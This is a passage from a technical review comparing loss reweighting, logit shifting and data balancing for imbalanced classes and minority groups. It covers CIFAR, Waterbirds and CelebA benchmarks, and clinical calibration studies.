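|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 35.6 | 56.8 / 3.2 | 49.9 / 9.8 | 48.6 / 5.6 |
| Weights | 66.5 / 40.4 | 58.2 / 6.1 | 48.8 / 6.6 | 46.2 / 4.4 |
| LDAM and late weights | 73.7 / 52.9 | 60.9 / 8.3 | 53.8 / 5.0 | 52.5 / 5.6 |
| Shift | 74.3 / 56.0 | 72.2 / 41.7 | 50.8 / 16.8 | 51.9 / 13.0 |

LDAM with late weights had higher balanced accuracy than the shift in all four versions of CIFAR-100 and in the milder long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the worst class was less than half the shift's. A model can therefore have a good average over 100 classes and still almost never recognise one of them.

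Results depend heavily on the experimental setup. On the step version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, LDAM with weights applied late in training scores 76.9% in Kini and colleagues' paper and 60.9% in Choi and Seo's. Choi and Seo made aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer the rare classes, and a different choice could explain part of the gap. Comparing methods using numbers copied from different papers can therefore introduce an error larger than the difference between the methods.

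Cortes and colleagues followed the setup of Menon and colleagues and tuned every method on separate validation images. The table shows their results for an imbalance ratio of 100, with summed class errors converted to averages. The last two rows are losses they propose.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, long tail | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long tail | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 36.6% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
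| Weights | 28.0% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 61.4% |
| Shift, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 27.0% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Weights and scaling | 21.9% | 25.7% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| Shift with generalised cross-entropy | 20.7% | 24.8% | 53.7% | 52.7% |

The paper's 12 settings also include a third dataset and a ratio of 1,000. Ordinary weights did worse than plain training in 11 of them, while the shift did better than plain training in all 12. The shift's multiplier was fixed at 1, so its advantage doesn't come from tuning its strength. The weights may do worse partly because they make the training steps larger. Weighting each example by one over its class frequency multiplies the average weight by the number of classes. Unless the code rescales the weights, training on CIFAR-100 starts with steps about 100 times as large at the same learning rate.

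The results for a ratio of 1,000 are less reliable because Cortes and colleagues removed images of the rarer classes from the test sets as well as the training sets. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so at that ratio a rare class would have 0.1 test images. Plain training on the step version has a total error of 12.5 out of a possible 100, which would be hard to explain if the 50 rare classes had been tested.

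These experiments use modest residual networks, so they don't show how large the gap is when fine-tuning a large pretrained model. The CLIP experiments by Mor and Carmon tested shifts and forms of scaling, so they don't settle how weights compare. The gap might be smaller for a pretrained model because it already has good features before the weights can disturb them, but this is only a guess.

### Combining weights, shifts and margins

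LDAM gives rare classes larger margins but corrects too little for class frequency, and weights applied late in training supply most of the missing correction. With unlimited data, the standard shift already makes the full correction, so adding full weights would overcorrect. Menon and colleagues still expect that late weights may help their loss too, because it did much better than LDAM when neither used them.

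Adding LDAM-style margins to the shift lowered the error on iNaturalist from 33.6% to 31.6%, slightly below the 32.0% of LDAM with late weights. A deeper network trained for 200 epochs reached 28.0%. But on ImageNet-LT the same combination raised the error from 48.9% to 51.3%, so larger margins for rare classes don't always help.

In tests by Cortes and colleagues, their weights-and-scaling loss corrects the main weakness of ordinary weights. It divides an example's logits by roughly the cube root of its class size, so common classes need a larger margin than rare ones. If the largest class has 100 times as many examples as the smallest, its examples need about 4.6 times the margin. Kini and colleagues scale in the opposite direction. In theory, the scaling of Cortes and colleagues helps rare classes early in training but would favour common ones after very long training. Dividing the logits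 also shrinks the early gradients, which may offset the large steps that the weights cause. The gain doesn't come from scaling alone, because their loss can also use generalised cross-entropy.

Jagati and colleagues combine a shift with weights that depend on the model's confidence. If p is the probability of the true class and f is the class's frequency, the weight is

- (e − f)^(0.75 − p) when p is below 0.75
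- (e − 1 + f)^(0.75 − p) otherwise

where e is 2.718. Class frequency hardly matters in this formula. On CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100, the largest class makes up 4.6% of the data. At p = 0, its examples have a weight of 2.09, compared with 2.12 for the rarest class, and at p = 1 both have a weight of about 0.87. The method is therefore a mild weighting of hard examples from any class, and most of the correction for rare classes has to come from the shift.

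The reported accuracies on that dataset fit this description. Confidence weights alone raised accuracy from 38.4% to 39.9%, while a shift alone gave 43.9% to 45.0%. Combining the weights with a shift gave 44.7% with the loss of Menon and colleagues and 48.9% with Balanced Softmax. These two losses are the same when τ = 1, so the difference probably reflects tuning or training rather than the method. Some baselines also match figures from earlier papers, and accuracy for the same ImageNet-LT setting is 45.6% in one table and 44.1% in another. On iNaturalist, adding the weights to Balanced Softmax raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 69.8% to 70.1%.

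## Benchmarks with minority groups

Studies of minority groups differ in how much they use group labels and when they stop training. Either choice can change worst-group accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, which is more than the usual difference between loss reweighting and logit shifting.

### Four datasets and three levels of group labels

Most studies use the four datasets below. The counts come from Sagawa and colleagues and from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

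| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
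| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of an identity, such as a religion | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without such a mention |

The correlations vary in strength. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others. Only 7% of all pairs contain such a word, however. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

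CivilComments has two versions. One merges eight identity categories into a single attribute, which gives four groups, and the other keeps the categories separate. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, use the merged version and note that the papers on Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting use the separate one. Results from the two versions are not comparable, because worst-group accuracy is a minimum over groups and tends to be lower when there are more of them.

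Studies can use group labels in training to set the weights or offsets, and in validation to choose the settings and stopping time that give the best worst-group accuracy. Some studies do both, some use the labels only in validation, and some do neither. The final test always uses the true groups.

### Adaptive weights when the groups are known

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, minimises the highest average loss of any group. It gives each group g a weight q_g. When training draws an example from group g, the algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(η · loss), rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step scaled by q_g. With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22 before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. After ten draws from each group at those losses, the ratio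 of the first group's weight to the second's has grown by a factor of 6.7.

The method stops working when a network fits all its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero and the weights hardly change. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy, in percent, that Sagawa and colleagues found under three training regimes.

| Training | Waterbirds: plain | Waterbirds: GroupDRO | CelebA: plain | CelebA: GroupDRO |
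|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, standard penalty | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Long, strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Regularisation alone lowered the worst-group accuracy of plain training, because a network that can't fit all the training data loses accuracy on the smallest groups first. GroupDRO prevents this by raising those groups' weights. On MultiNLI, early stopping raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% and left plain training at about 66%.

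Sagawa and colleagues also tested fixed weights inversely proportional to group size, tuning the penalty and the stopping time. These reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. Part of GroupDRO's lead may come from an extra term, C/√n_g, which it adds to the loss of a group with n_g examples because small groups overfit more. With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. In the runs with a strong penalty, it raised GroupDRO's result on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

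On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached 64.8%, slightly less than plain training. They give half the total weight to the 7% of pairs with a negation word, regardless of the model's loss on those pairs. GroupDRO raises a group's weight only while its loss is high. For convex problems, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

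### Known groups after 300 epochs

Kini and colleagues tested group-level shifts and scaling on Waterbirds with true group labels. They trained for 300 epochs and measured accuracy after the last one, without early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Correction | Alone | With GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Group shift | 70.1 | 74.3 |
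| Group scaling | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Shift and scaling | 76.7 | 78.9 |

The shift alone improved plain training by 2.0 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, and it didn't improve GroupDRO. Scaling added 7.3 points to plain training and 4.7 to GroupDRO. The theory of separable data also predicts that scaling helps more than the shift when training is long.

However, the experiment used a weaker shift than the logarithm of group frequency. If β is a group's size divided by that of the largest group, the offset was −β^(−0.3) and the multiplier was β^0.3. The exponent was not tuned. The offsets are therefore −3.46 for waterbirds on land and −1 for landbirds on land. In the paper's many-class formula, these lower the waterbird logit by 2.46 relative to the landbird logit, whereas log frequencies would lower it by 4.13. But the paper cites its two-class formula for this experiment,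 where the same signs would shift the logit in the minority's favor. This is probably a notation error, but it makes the shift's small effect harder to interpret.

### Results when training has no group labels

Bayat and colleagues compare memorization-aware training, their per-example shift, with other methods at all three levels of access. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The "discovered groups" method uses the same pair of held-out networks as memorization-aware training, sorts examples into groups by the networks' mistakes, and then applies GroupDRO.

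| Group labels | Method | Type | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | GroupDRO | Weights | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Validation | Plain training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Validation | Learning from Failure | Weights | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| Validation | Just Train Twice | Weights | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
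| Validation | Automatic feature reweighting | Weights | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Validation | Logit correction | Shift | 90.5 | 88.1 | – | 70.3 |
| Validation | Memorization-aware training | Shift | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| None | Plain training | None | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| None | Unsupervised logit adjustment | Shift | 86.1 | 86.5 | – | – |
| None | Discovered groups | Weights | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
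| None | Memorization-aware training | Shift | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

With group labels for validation, memorization-aware training scores 8.5 points higher than automatic feature reweighting on CelebA and 5.3 points higher on CivilComments, but 2.3 points lower on Waterbirds. Logit shifts can still work well on Waterbirds, where logit correction has the highest score. On CivilComments, memorization-aware training's higher score comes with lower average accuracy, 84.3% compared with 89.8% for automatic feature reweighting.

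These gaps don't measure the difference between shifting and weighting, because automatic feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a fifth of the data, while memorization-aware training trains the whole network. The closest comparison is the one with discovered groups, because both methods rely on the same auxiliary networks and Bayat and colleagues followed the experimental settings of the paper that introduced them. Without any group labels, the two methods differ by less than one point on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and weighting scores 4.1 points higher on CivilComments.

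The weaker result on CivilComments seems to come from model selection. Memorization-aware training scored 74.0% there when the settings and stopping time were chosen using true validation groups, and 68.1% when they were chosen using groups inferred from the auxiliary networks. The training loss was the same in both cases. On the other three datasets, using inferred groups lowered the score by at most 1.6 points.

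### Why a group shift looks weak in one study and strong in another

On Waterbirds, a group shift with true group labels reached 70.1% in Kini and colleagues' experiment, while logit correction reached 90.5% with estimated groups. Estimated groups are unlikely to work better than true ones, so something else must explain the gap.

The stopping time probably explains most of the gap. On the same data, GroupDRO scored 91.4% when Sagawa and colleagues tuned its penalty and stopping time, and 75.2% at the last epoch in the runs by Kini and colleagues. Training to the last epoch should similarly reduce the accuracy of a fixed shift, because its effect also weakens once the network fits its training data. The smaller offsets that Kini and colleagues used may account for some of the rest, and logit correction also has the advantage of mixing images from minority and majority groups.

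Copied baselines make comparisons between papers even less reliable. Bayat and colleagues ran plain training, GroupDRO and their own method, memorization-aware training, but took the other results from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues also copied most of their baselines. For Just Train Twice on CivilComments, Liu and colleagues report 69.3%, Bayat and colleagues report 64.3%, and Idrissi and colleagues measured 67.8% when they ran the method themselves. Memorization-aware training leads Just Train Twice by 4.7, 9.7 or 6.2 points, depending on which of these figures is used.

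Results for plain training vary even more. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 68.1% in Kini and colleagues, 72.6% in Bayat and colleagues, and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it carefully. An improvement over a poorly tuned baseline can therefore disappear when the baseline is tuned equally well. The table above also shows an odd result on CelebA, where plain training scored higher without group labels (54.3%) than with them (47.2%), even though the labels make it possible to choose a model by worst-group accuracy, which should help.

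### Separating the shift from the mixing of images

Liu and colleagues used bFFHQ, a set of face photographs, to measure how much each part of logit correction contributes. The task is to tell young people from old, and the spurious attribute is gender. All but 0.5% of the photographs show young women or old men. The table gives accuracy on the exceptions, which are young men and old women.

| | Without mixing | With mixing |
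|---|---|---|
| No shift | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Shift | 66.5% | 69.7% |

The shift alone provides 9.6 points of the 12.8-point gain, and adding mixing provides the other 3.2. Mixing helps more without the shift, so their gains partly overlap.

Learning from Failure, which Liu and colleagues describe as the same pipeline with weights in place of the shift, scored 62.2% on the same data, 4.3 points below the shift. This gap depends on the choice of weights as well as on the difference between weighting and shifting, because Learning from Failure computes its weights by comparing the losses of two models, and these are not the weights that would match the shift's optimum with unlimited data.

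Another of their experiments removes this problem by giving both corrections the true groups and using weights that are consistent for group-balanced accuracy. Plain training scored 39.5%, loss reweighting 42.1% and logit shifting 54.3%. The score for plain training suggests that the data were Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each class usually appears with its own kind of image corruption and 5% of the images are exceptions. This experiment is the most direct evidence for shifts when the groups are known.

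This result is stronger evidence against fixed inverse-frequency weights than against weighting in general. With ten classes, ten kinds of corruption and 5% exceptions, inverse-frequency weighting gives each exception more than 170 times the weight of a typical image, which makes training unstable. GroupDRO, which adapts its weights, scored 57.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same 5% rate. Liu and colleagues copied that figure from an earlier paper with the same settings, so a weighting method that used true group labels did at least as well as the logit shift.

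### Simple balancing is hard to beat

Idrissi and colleagues reran several methods under one protocol and compared them with simple balancing. They balanced classes or groups either by drawing rare examples more often, which on average is the same as giving them more weight, or by deleting examples until all classes or groups were the same size. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with five runs each, and chose between combinations by worst-group validation accuracy.

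The first four columns give worst-group test accuracy in percent. The last two give the average number of points lost by selecting models on average validation accuracy and by training without early stopping or strong weight decay, respectively.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | No validation groups | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
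| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| Class resampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Class deletion | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Group resampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Group deletion | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 14.9 | 10.3 |

Class resampling, which needs no group labels in training and no auxiliary model, roughly matched or beat Just Train Twice on every dataset. Among the methods that use group labels, only GroupDRO clearly beat simple balancing, and only on MultiNLI. Group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Removing them from validation lowered scores by 10 to 24 points, while adding them to training raised the average for resampling by only 2.2.

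The last column supports the theory that the effect of weights fades during training. Without strong regularisation, group resampling lost 12.0 points and group deletion only 1.5. Deletion removes examples that could have been support vectors, so its effect doesn't depend on stopping early. On Waterbirds, group resampling did best with very strong weight decay and only 3 epochs of training, while group deletion trained for about 175 epochs. Deletion reached 89.1% with just 224 images, 56 from each group. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

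Class balancing can probably replace group balancing when the class-level logit offset, computed from log frequencies, is close to the right offset for each group. On CivilComments, the right group offsets lower the "toxic" logit by 1.63 for comments that mention an identity and by 2.45 for the rest, and the class-level offset of 2.06 is close to both. On CelebA, the group offsets lower the "blond" logit by 1.14 for women and 3.88 for men, and the class-level offset is 1.74, which is far too small for men. On Waterbirds, the class-level offset is wrong by about 2.9 on either background. Class resampling improves on plain training in the same order, by 6.2 points on CivilComments, 3.2 on CelebA and 0.6 on Waterbirds, though the last two gains are within the variation between runs.

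Deleting examples to balance the classes can raise or lower worst-group accuracy. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) explains that the effect depends on which classes the small groups belong to. Deletion lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so deletion keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

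LaBonte and colleagues trained without early stopping, for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA, and found that class resampling collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments just as class weighting does. They also tried a compromise, deleting some of the common class and then resampling the rest to balance the classes. This beat weighting, resampling and deletion alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it did not beat deletion on CelebA.

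Larger models benefit from balancing too. Zhang reports that, with this mixed method, increasing an image network from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.2% to 81.1%. Without class balancing, larger models sometimes lost more than 10 points.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on last-layer retraining also finds that balance matters more than the method that produces it. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the data used to train the whole network and in the held-out data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining tended to improve worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was better balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the accuracy of a retrained layer had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio.

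Hill and colleagues therefore attribute the success of automatic feature reweighting to implicit group balancing. They also found that earlier results for class-balanced retraining on Waterbirds had a hidden advantage, because those experiments used half of the validation set, which has better group balance than the training set. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and plain training beat every version of last-layer retraining.

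Results in newer papers are still hard to compare. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes generating extra training images, runs its own plain baseline but takes the other results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift from their original papers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which extends GroupDRO, still uses worst-group validation accuracy to choose its settings and when to stop training. It also adds two useful tests on Waterbirds. One uses corrected labels, and the other changes the mix of species in the minority group. Most of the older methods lost notable worst-group accuracy when the species changed, so balancing the known groups doesn't guarantee good results on new kinds of minority examples.

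Worst-group accuracy can vary widely with the set-up. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), it ranged from 20% to 84% for plain training across settings on Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper's results for robust methods also differed greatly from published ones, although it retrained only the last layer and used a different evaluation set.

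## Applied data: precision, calibration and effects across groups

Benchmarks usually count every class or group equally, but rare classes are still rare when the model is used. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a model detects 90% of them while falsely flagging 5% of healthy people. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, but its precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is only 15%. On a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, its precision would be 95%. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* proves that, for a fixed classifier and a large test set, the share of detections that are false alarms never falls as the rare class gets rarer.

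### Precision on rare cell types

In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) compared six losses for identifying a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of three datasets, covering multiple sclerosis, blood and the pancreas. They ran each combination of loss, model and dataset three times, for a total of 162 runs. They called a cell type rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells.

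The table averages their results over the nine model-dataset combinations. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks members of a class above other cells, regardless of the threshold.

| Loss | Recall, rare classes | Change in average F1, all classes | Ranking score, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
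| Plain training | 63.9% | – | 0.712 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 69.8% | +0.026 | 0.728 |
| Class-balanced weights | 69.3% | +0.026 | 0.734 |
| Focal loss | 64.5% | +0.002 | 0.719 |
| LDAM | 67.9% | +0.022 | 0.690 |
| Class-level shift | 69.4% | −0.016 | 0.700 |

Class-balanced weights are a milder form of inverse-frequency weights. With the setting used here, a class of 100 cells gets about 64 times the weight of a class of 10,000, instead of 100 times. These weights raised rare-class recall by 5.4 percentage points and precision by 3.1. The logit shift raised recall by about as much but had the lowest precision of the six losses, up to 10.6 percentage points below the best. Dong and Zhong conclude that the shift mainly moved the decision threshold instead of separating the classes better.

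The ranking scores support this explanation. Moving a threshold should leave the ranking roughly unchanged, and the shift scored only 0.012 below plain training, when scores varied by about 0.08 between runs. This comparison is inexact because, with many classes, an offset on one class also changes the probabilities of the others. The paper doesn't run a more direct test, which would apply a post-hoc shift to the plainly trained models and compare precision at equal recall.

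A likely reason the weights did better is that the networks fitted most of their training cells, in which case the effect of weights fades faster than that of a shift and leaves a milder correction. Threshold movement doesn't explain the difference, because with unlimited data inverse-frequency weights move the boundary as far as the shift does and should lower precision as much. The full shift is also designed for balanced error, which doesn't reward precision. A smaller multiplier on the shift might have given a better F1, but the benchmark used default settings throughout.

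Two other conclusions in the paper need caution. Across 19 rare classes, the gain from switching losses was larger for classes with fewer training cells (a correlation of −0.77). But the gain is the best F1 of all six losses minus that of plain training, so it can't be negative, and noisier results for small classes would inflate it. The paper also argues that better losses could help two cell types with only three training cells each, because a new linear classifier on the same features recognised them better. But that classifier had far more examples, because it learned from the test cells, which included 34 of one type and 82 of the other.

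### Calibration and how to restore it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should have the disease. Doctors often need the probability, not just a yes-or-no prediction, because the right threshold depends on the treatment and the patient.

Both corrections raise the predicted probability of the rare class, which distorts calibration by design. If the model is well fitted, adding the offsets back to the logits or subtracting the log weights from them restores calibration, as in the theory for unlimited data.

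van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, show what happens without this step. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of them malignant, and fitted logistic regressions to estimate the risk of cancer. They balanced the training data in three ways: deleting benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, and SMOTE, which creates synthetic rare examples by interpolating between real ones. They didn't test loss weights, but duplicating examples has nearly the same effect.

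None of the three methods made the model better at ranking patients, and all of them made the predicted risks far too high. The calibration intercept is the amount to add to every log-odds to make the average predicted risk match the observed rate. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. Balancing multiplies the odds by the ratio of common to rare examples, which gives the expected values below. The last three rows come from simulations in the same paper.

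| Data | Share with the outcome | Expected intercept | Observed intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The distortion therefore matches the known shift almost exactly. Refitting only the intercept on the original training data brought the median intercepts in the simulations back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where unpenalised models had only about 50 training examples. SMOTE also made many predictions too extreme, which changing the intercept can't fix.

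Balancing was also unnecessary for finding more cancers. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected model detected 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering its threshold to 19%, the share of malignant cases in training, gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing, roughly 70% to 75% each. If doctors refer women at a predicted risk of 30%, a balanced model flags anyone whose true risk is above about 9%. By the paper's measure of net benefit, which weighs detected cancers against unnecessary referrals, the balanced models were worse at the 30% threshold than referring no one.

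### Later clinical evidence

Later work extends these results to other algorithms. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which uncorrected machine-learning models were always calibrated as well as or better than corrected ones, and recalibration couldn't always fix the corrected models. It also describes a study by Piccininni and colleagues of 1,566 models on four health databases, in which resampling generally led models to overestimate risks without improving ranking. None of the 71 empirical studies collected in the review reported a calibration measure.

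Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing the classes lowered the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking, by 0.002 to 0.01 on average. It also raised the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080.

Their individual results show that simply subtracting the expected shift from the log-odds can fail for flexible models. In data on undiagnosed diabetes, where 4% of people had the disease, the expected intercept was −3.18, and one boosted-tree model had −3.27 after duplication. But when another boosted-tree model predicted death in intensive care, the expected intercept was −3.03 and the observed one was only −0.91. Subtracting the full 3.03 from that model's log-odds would make its risk estimates much too low. Deleting common examples from the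 same data instead gave −3.16, close to the expected value. A flexible model can fit repeated examples so closely that the extra copies hardly matter, much as loss weights lose their effect on separable data.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested class weights on two kinds of tree ensemble. Across five datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with weights, 0.064 with duplication of minority examples and 0.186 with deletion of majority examples. The trees were fully grown, which may partly explain why weights had so little effect, because a leaf that contains only one class gives the same probability whatever the weights. On the most imbalanced dataset, deletion produced a gap of 0.395, which Liu attributes mainly to the small training set of about 50 examples. However, the control experiment used another balanced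 sample of the same size, so it didn't separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing. A model that always predicted 50% would have a gap of 0.486 on that dataset, so the false base rate in the balanced sample may account for much of the gap.

Estimating the correction from held-out data is therefore safer than assuming its size. Platt scaling fits a new intercept and slope to the log-odds. In Liu's tests, it reduced the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, while a formula based only on class frequencies didn't help. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that fitting the intercept and slope together generally worked better than fitting the intercept alone.

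*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model by Sanderson and colleagues that gave people who died by suicide 124 times the weight of others. Without correction, such a weight can turn a true risk of 0.8% into a predicted risk of 50%. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* rejects oversampling because it would distort the base rate, yet gives positive examples 22 times the weight of negative ones. In theory, this weighting distorts the raw probabilities as much as equivalent oversampling would, so they need the same recalibration.

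### When fairness weights shift a whole group

Some weights aim to make predictions fairer between groups of people, and these can shift the predictions for a whole group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common method by Kamiran and Calders, which gives each example the weight

P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label)

The weighting makes group and label independent in the weighted data. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members have a disease, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate is 10.7%. Sick members of the minority get a weight of 0.107/0.135 = 0.79 and healthy ones get 0.893/0.865 = 1.03. The logarithm of the ratio of these two weights is −0.26, and this is the shift the weights produce in the minority's log-odds. A correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership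 therefore predicts log-odds 0.26 lower for everyone in the minority than it would without the weights.

The shift moves each group towards the overall rate, which lies closer to that of the larger group. When the majority had the higher rate (10% against 7%), its shift was only −0.07. A small group with a high rate is therefore harmed most. After the shift, a model with a 50% threshold fails to flag members of the minority whose true risk is between 50% and 56%.

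All the paper's own results come from simulated data with accurate labels, repeated 3,000 times. For the high-rate minority, the share of cases missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The majority's share fell by about 2.1 percentage points. In a mixed population of 10,000, that means about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. This shift can't be seen from overall accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The gap between the groups' shares of missed cases narrowed, but three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority.

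The minority's share of missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points with all six types of classifier tested. With a decision tree, the groups had almost equal rates of missed cases before reweighting, but the rates differed by 4.3 points afterwards.

Ionescu and colleagues cite studies that found similar patterns in real data, but real labels may be biased. For example, if doctors screen a group less often for postpartum depression, its recorded rate may be too low. Reweighting would then raise the group's predicted risks and might correct the bias. The simulations also gave every model the group label as an input. Without it, the weights could act only through features that correlate with the group, and their effects would be harder to predict.

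### When only part of the rare class is missing

A class-level correction assumes that examples of the rare class are missing at the same rate everywhere. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, study cases where this is false. Small firms that go bankrupt, for instance, may disappear from the records while large ones remain. If π₁(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that a rare or a common example with features x enters the data, then

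recorded log-odds = true log-odds + log(π₁(x)/π₀(x))

A single class-level shift can remove the last term if it is constant, but if it varies, the right correction is a per-example shift. Suppose there are equal numbers of small and large firms, all with a true bankruptcy risk of 20%, but the records omit 19 in every 20 small firms that went bankrupt and include all other firms. The recorded risk is then 1.2% for small firms and 20% for large ones. A single shift that restores the overall odds changes these to 2.3% and 32%, so it still badly underestimates the risk for small firms and now overestimates it for large ones.

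The records alone aren't enough to determine the right shift, because a low rate of recorded bankruptcies could mean that few small firms fail or that few failures are recorded. Hosseininasab and Shugan therefore propose an approximate method that divides the common class into regions, trains a model on each region together with all the rare examples, and averages the models.

The method was tested on eight tabular datasets with roughly balanced classes. To simulate missing data, 95% of the rare training examples were deleted, mostly from one end of a chosen feature's range. Some of the rare examples are probably synthetic, since the abalone and yeast tables have more rows than the original datasets. On test data with no deletions, average F1 was 33.6 without correction, 46.0 with inverse-frequency weights, 48.9 with a tuned post-hoc shift and 67.8 with the new method. Models trained on the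 full data scored 95.2. When the deletions were random, the new method did slightly worse than existing ones.

The paper also reports a score of 13.4 for a logit shift during training, far below the score for plain training. This is poor evidence against such shifts, because a correctly applied shift makes a model predict the rare class more often, which should help on balanced test data. The low score suggests an implementation error.

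Ordinary validation can hide localised imbalance, because the held-out records are missing the same kinds of examples as the training data. In the regions with few deletions, plain models trained on the damaged data scored higher than models trained on the full data. Recalibrating on such records has the same weakness, since it matches the predictions to the recorded bankruptcies and leaves the predicted risk for small firms too low. Correcting this requires outside information, such as a follow-up of firms that disappeared from the records.
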